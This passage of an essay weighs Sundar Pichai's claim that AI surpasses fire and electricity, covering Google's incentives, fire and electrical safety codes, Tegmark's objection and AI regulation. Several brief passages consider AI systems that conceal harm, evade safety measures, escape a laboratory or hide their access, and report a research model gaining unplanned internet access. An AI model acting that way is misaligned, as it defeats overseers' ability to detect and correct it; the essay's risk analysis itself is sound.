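Epochalism goes further than the recency bias that Pichai himself raised. An epochalist sets the past aside altogether because the old rules supposedly no longer apply, so a forty-year delay in electrification looks irrelevant. Pichai's use of "will ever" in 2021 is an extreme case of epochalism.

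Claims like Pichai's are common in writing about AI. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise authors who offer "sweeping visions" of information technology completely transforming society. They quote the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone".

But historic breaks do happen. Someone in Manchester in 1800 who said that machines were about to change how nearly everyone lived would have sounded like what Morozov calls an epochalist, and would have been right. His criticism is a good reason to ask for evidence, especially since most announced revolutions turn out to be smaller than promised, but we can't use it to identify which claims are exaggerated.

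### What Google gains

Google has plenty to gain if people believe Pichai, most obviously in justifying its investment. Alphabet planned to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune, and Pichai defended the industry's spending by calling this "a transformational moment" like earlier industrial revolutions. Shareholders would find such sums much harder to accept if they thought AI was only a useful improvement in software.

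The claim may also bring in customers, since Google sells AI computing to other companies. Funk gave the example of consultants who predicted in the 2010s that AI would add about $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, then sold governments and companies advice on how to get their share.

The claim probably also helps Google recruit. Kara Swisher said at the 2018 town hall that Google employed more AI researchers than anyone else. These researchers can choose where to work, and "the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" is a better pitch than improving advertisements. The claim also raises Google's standing, because political leaders have more reason to listen to someone building a technology that important than to someone running a search engine.

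Pichai has also said things that don't obviously help Google. In November 2025 he told BBC News that there were "elements of irrationality" in the AI boom, that the industry could "overshoot", and that no company would be immune if the bubble burst, "including us". Chief executives rarely volunteer this about their own industry, so his remarks are modest evidence that he is not simply promoting AI. They would be stronger evidence if Jamie Dimon of JP Morgan had not already given a similar warning, and if Pichai had not added that Google was better placed than others to cope.

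He also compared AI with the internet, which had attracted "a lot of excess investment" and was still profound. This is a good point, because investors can lose fortunes on a technology that goes on to change the world. Neither a crash nor Alphabet's share price would show whether Pichai is right about AI's importance. The comparison is also convenient for him, because it protects his claim from the bad news most likely to make it look wrong. Some bubbles, such as the Dutch tulip speculation of the 1630s, leave no important technology behind.

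None of this makes the claim false, but Pichai's word should be treated as weak evidence. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works and would probably say so either way, so people look for trials. Similarly, if Pichai would have made the comparison whether or not AI was going to surpass electricity, his making it should hardly change anyone's mind. His critics have interests too. Funk had written a book about bubbles, and Narayanan and Kapoor were turning their essay into a book.

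Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of computer scientists, economists and policy experts. The leaders of the top AI companies, however, predicted much faster progress than the median expert. This rough comparison suggests that working in the industry may not distort people's forecasts much. Leading an AI company might distort them, or people who already believed in AI might be more likely to become leaders.

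Hype means claims that go beyond the evidence and benefit the people who make them, and Pichai's present-tense claim in 2018 meets that definition. The forecast is more credible, at least for the comparison with electricity, because experts with much less at stake give it about a one-in-three chance of coming true by 2040. It is still hype when Pichai states it as a certainty, as he usually does.

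## What the comparison implies for risk and regulation

When Pichai defended his comparison in 2018 by saying that fire "kills people, too", he was also describing a way of making technology safe in which people adopt something useful, it hurts some of them, and they learn to control it. Five days later at Davos, he applied this to technology in general. The World Economic Forum quoted him as saying that "you need to learn to harness the benefits while minimising the downsides".

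Fire and electricity did become much safer in roughly this way, but the method worked only under certain conditions, and those conditions matter for AI.

### How fire and electricity became safer

The Great Fire of London destroyed 13,200 houses and 87 churches in September 1666, according to UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*. In February 1667 Parliament required builders to use brick or stone for new buildings. The law, the *Rebuilding of London Act 1666*, also had the city authorities elect surveyors to prevent irregular building. (The English year then began in March, hence the date in the title.)

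Parliament acted about five months after the Great Fire of 1666, but London had already burned in 1135 and 1212. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet* lists dozens of city fires and argues that no single invention ended them. Cities needed steam pumps, hydrants, telegraph alarms, sprinklers and professional fire brigades as well as brick. They also needed rules about exits, which owed a lot to the Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist fire of 1911, each of which killed more than a hundred people.

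People learned faster with electricity. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) reports that a group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered. By 1896 the United States had five incompatible electrical codes. That March, 23 people from engineering, insurance, telegraph and manufacturing organisations met in New York to write a single code. They borrowed from the existing codes and from German and English rules, and sent a draft to 1,200 people for comment. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' body, issued the National Electrical Code in 1897, fifteen years after Edison opened his Pearl Street power station.

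Insurers also paid for testing. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 Chicago world's fair, opened a laboratory the next year with two employees and $350 of equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark still appears on electrical goods. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* reports that the fair had no major electrical fire, while Earley writes that the front of one building often caught fire. Both accounts can be true if the fires were small, and small fires are useful for learning about electrical hazards.

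Insurers were well suited to setting safety standards because they lost money when a mill burned down and when nobody built mills. According to the minutes of the 1896 meeting, one speaker warned that costly standards would "stagnate the whole business", and thought British rules had already done so in London. Technology companies make a similar complaint today. But the insurers had a loss rate of 23 mills in 65, and they could refuse to cover a mill that ignored the rules. Nobody has a loss rate for AI catastrophes, and no insurer could pay for the damage from one.

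### Tegmark's objection

The physicist Max Tegmark had criticized this reliance on learning from mistakes three months before Pichai's town hall. "We messed up with fire and then invented fire extinguishers," he wrote in *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), an essay for American public radio (NHPR). He thought this approach had worked well enough for fire and cars, but called it an "awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), arguing that even one mistake with them is unacceptable. In a 2018 TED talk, transcribed on Amara, he argued for planning ahead because the first time "might be the only time we'll get".

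Tegmark's model was the Apollo programme, whose leaders tried to think through everything that could go wrong before they sent anyone to the Moon. It is an awkward example, because even these very careful planners missed something that they learned from an accident. In January 1967 a fire on the launch pad killed three Apollo astronauts. The programme survived, so NASA could learn from the fire, and it redesigned the hatch and removed much of the flammable material from the cabin.

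The fire model only works for AI if early accidents are survivable and resemble the later, larger ones, and if people act on the early ones in time. The resemblance is the most doubtful assumption. A fire in a mill and a fire in a city are the same chemical process, but a weak AI system may do harm by mistake, while a much stronger one might do harm competently and conceal it. Engineers might learn little about the second problem from fixing the first.

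Tegmark has to assume that an AI accident could be irreversible, that smaller accidents would not give enough warning, and that people can work out how to prevent a failure they have never seen. If they can't, his advice to "get things right the first time" is still good, but they can follow it only by not building the AI.

In *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tegmark defended a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. His opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, put more weight on experimentation, competition and the practical difficulties of a ban. They disagree partly about whether researchers can learn to make such a system safe without building something close to it.

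The Roots of Progress concedes that some disasters may be too catastrophic to learn from, but still recommends adopting any measure that adds some safety. This is sensible for most of the harm AI does, which will probably be local, frequent and correctable, like fire damage. Tegmark's objection applies to a small class of accidents. Partial measures are worth having against those too, as long as nobody assumes they are sufficient.

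Pichai argues that AI will surpass fire because it can improve itself. If he is right, fire is a worse guide to the risks of AI, because fire does not get better at evading safety measures. The more AI differs from older technologies in this respect, the less we can infer about its safety from their record.

### What Pichai has asked governments to do

Pichai's first policy proposal, made at Davos in 2018, was for international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement, which is far more ambitious than a building code. "Countries need to demilitarize AI," he added. The insurance trade site Carrier Management reported that he returned to the climate comparison two years later, saying that "AI is no different from the climate" and that safety needs a global framework.

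The climate is a very different model from fire, and closer to Tegmark's approach, because governments signed the Paris agreement to limit damage before the worst of it arrived. The agreement also shows how hard it is to act early. The United States announced in June 2017 that it was leaving, less than eight months before Pichai held the agreement up as an example.

In January 2020 Pichai published an article in the *Financial Times* saying that AI is "too important not to" regulate. 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020) quotes him as saying that companies can't build a technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". He wanted governments to start from existing medical rules for devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, and to write new rules for self-driving cars.

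Pichai's claim that AI is more profound than electricity or fire is consistent with calling for regulation, since a more powerful technology presumably needs more oversight. Government Technology's *Why Does Google Want Government to Regulate AI?* nevertheless reported that Google's call for regulation raised eyebrows, given his comparison. The timing was a better reason for suspicion, because the European Union was preparing rules for AI in high-risk sectors. TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) described Pichai's article as a "preemptive strike", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) remarked that technology executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms".

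In April 2023 Pichai asked more narrowly for laws against deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. He said Google would keep improving its detection, as it had with spam, but that this might not be enough. According to Prakash, he said "there have to be consequences" for making deepfake videos that harm society. This follows the fire model closely, since people had already seen the harm and could describe what they wanted to forbid.

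By February 2025 Pichai was stressing the risks of caution, telling the AI Action Summit in Paris that "the biggest risk could be missing out." Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) described the summit as largely a celebration of AI's benefits, unlike the two before it.

The remark reflects a change in Pichai's emphasis more than in his view, since he had ended the 2020 article by saying that the biggest risk may be failing to use AI to improve lives. In 2020 he used the line to close an argument for regulation, whereas in *The AI Action Summit* (Pichai, 2025), the prepared text of the Paris speech, he used it to urge governments on. He did ask them to address risks, but without "stymying innovation", and to fill gaps in existing law rather than write "entirely new laws wholesale". He also wanted countries to align their rules.

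Pichai defended this optimism with history. Every generation fears that new technology will make life worse for the next, he said, "and yet, it's almost always the opposite". He had learned mathematics with logarithmic tables and felt uneasy watching his children use smartphones, but they turned out fine. This is weak evidence about catastrophe. If a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to record it, so the historical record would look reassuring whether or not the danger was real.

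In New Delhi in February 2026, Pichai said governments should both regulate AI, "setting important rules of the road", and innovate by bringing it into public services and speeding up its adoption. These roles can conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought its promotion of the industry had weakened its oversight. A government whose health service depends on AI may likewise be slow to find fault with it.

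### What Google has done

Google made its most concrete safety promise in 2018, after its staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons designed to hurt people, or surveillance tools that violate "internationally accepted norms".

On 4 February 2025, six days before Pichai spoke in Paris, Google removed that promise. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security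 (Fortune, 2025). *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the company of breaking its promise and calls the new language vague.

The vagueness is the stronger complaint, because outsiders can hardly check whether Google's oversight is "appropriate", whereas they could check whether it was building weapons. The charge of hypocrisy is weaker, because Pichai had asked *countries* to demilitarise AI, which they hadn't done, and Google's principles had never ruled out selling to the military. Hassabis and Manyika's argument is also reasonable on its own terms, because one company's refusal may achieve little if its rivals accept the work. But every company and country can reason this way, which is why Pichai had wanted an agreement.

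The electrical code lasted partly because insurers could enforce it. No one outside Google could enforce its AI principles, so the company could delete a promise from them in a day.

Google's lobbying has mostly followed the line Pichai took in Paris. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state rules on the most advanced AI models. That July it agreed to sign the European Union's voluntary code for such models, but warned that the code and the AI Act behind it could slow AI development in Europe. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told a Brussels audience that faster AI innovation could be worth an extra €450 billion to Europe.

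The 1896 meeting is a good precedent for replacing many rules with one, because its members also thought that clashing codes were bad for business. But they wrote the national code first. If Congress overrode state rules without passing comparable ones of its own, it would leave no code in place.

In October 2026 Manyika repeated Pichai's old phrase, saying that AI is "too important not to regulate". Kanchwala (2026), in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'*, also quotes him as saying that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". This goes further than anything Pichai said in Paris, because following it would mean slowing down whenever safety falls behind. The difficulty is who decides when that has happened. Since 2024 Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework, which names levels of capability that call for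 extra precautions, but Google wrote the framework and can change it, as it changed its AI principles.

### Pichai on the chance of catastrophe

Lex Fridman asked Pichai in June 2025 for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilisation. Fridman put his own at about 10%. Pichai gave no number, but said that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" and that he was still optimistic. He argued that if the danger were high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent it, so the risk had a "self-modulating aspect".

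The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript prints this answer twice. In the opening highlights, the words "that doesn't mean I think" come before "the underlying risk", which taken literally would mean Pichai doesn't think the risk is high. But his next words, "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", make more sense if he had just called the risk high, so he most likely broke off and restarted the sentence.

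Some invented numbers make his argument easier to judge. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if nobody responds, and a serious worldwide response would cut it by four-fifths, to 6%.

- If the chance of such a response is 50%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18%.
- If the chance is 90%, the overall risk is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 6% = 8.4%.

A response can greatly lower the risk, but 8.4% is still a very high chance of losing civilisation. Pichai's optimism is justified only if the response is nearly certain to happen and nearly perfect. He admitted in the same answer that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity".

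A response like that depends on at least three conditions. People must be able to see a warning, because they react to the danger they perceive, not the actual danger. Enough of the people who matter must agree on what to do, and they must have time to do it.

Governments have acted together on a global risk before. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible. The warning was clear, few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. Decades of warnings about climate change, which Pichai chose as the closest comparison, have produced a much weaker response.

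OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is a small test of the fire model for AI. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains them without live internet access and has a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The fire model worked well in this case, because OpenAI noticed a limited failure, stopped and changed its methods.

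But the conditions were unusually easy to meet. OpenAI saw the warning in its own systems, needed nobody else's agreement, and had time because the model's access was limited. If a model had hidden its access, OpenAI might have had no warning. Although the episode is good evidence that a company can stop for eleven days, it only weakly supports the idea that rival companies and governments would stop together for years.

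Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress the same month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not passed. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November 2026, objected that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

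Even members of one legislature don't agree here, and an American law would not bind China. But this shouldn't count heavily against Pichai, because most bills in Congress fail and this one was only about three months old in early December. Many members may also think the risk is low, in which case his argument doesn't predict that they would act. The bill could go unpassed because there is little danger or because people haven't noticed the danger. Pichai's argument gives no way to tell which is true, and if AI research keeps accelerating, there will be less time to find out.

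### Electricity or nuclear weapons

People who compare AI with electricity tend to want different rules from people who compare it with nuclear weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that scholars too often treat AI as a narrow advance like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. In their view, it is more like electricity, whose military effects were broad, slow and dependent on civilian industry.

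The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar, perhaps the most important military use of electricity, did not arrive until the Second World War. The United States, by contrast, dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after first testing one.

Ding and Dafoe also compare Britain with Russia. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and German forces could read detailed Russian orders sent by radio. Yet Russian submarines were close to Britain's in quality, because a country with little electrical industry could build a good submarine even though it couldn't electrify an army. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s.

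Their subject is military power, but the contrast matters for regulation too. If AI is like electricity, its dangers will mostly depend on where people use it. Medical regulators should then judge AI in hospitals and transport regulators AI in cars, and there will be time to correct their mistakes. This is close to what Pichai proposed in 2020 and 2025. He told Fridman that AI tools for artists were like an electricity supply, whose provider is "not thinking about the use cases on top of it", though he added that society must decide what is acceptable.

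If AI is more like nuclear weapons, the technology itself is dangerous, whoever uses it. Governments should then control the few companies able to build the most powerful systems, through licences, inspections and limits on what they may train. A hospital regulator can't do much about a model that escapes from a laboratory before any hospital has bought it. But nuclear inspectors can track uranium, which is scarce and hard to enrich, whereas anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it, so governments would have to impose controls before or during training.

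Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that some AI systems can act autonomously, which electricity can't. That is a reason to doubt that sector regulators would be enough, but it doesn't justify doing without them. Governments already combine lighter and stricter rules for electricity. A company can sell a lamp once it meets ordinary product standards, but it needs a licence to build a nuclear reactor, even though both may be part of the same electricity supply.
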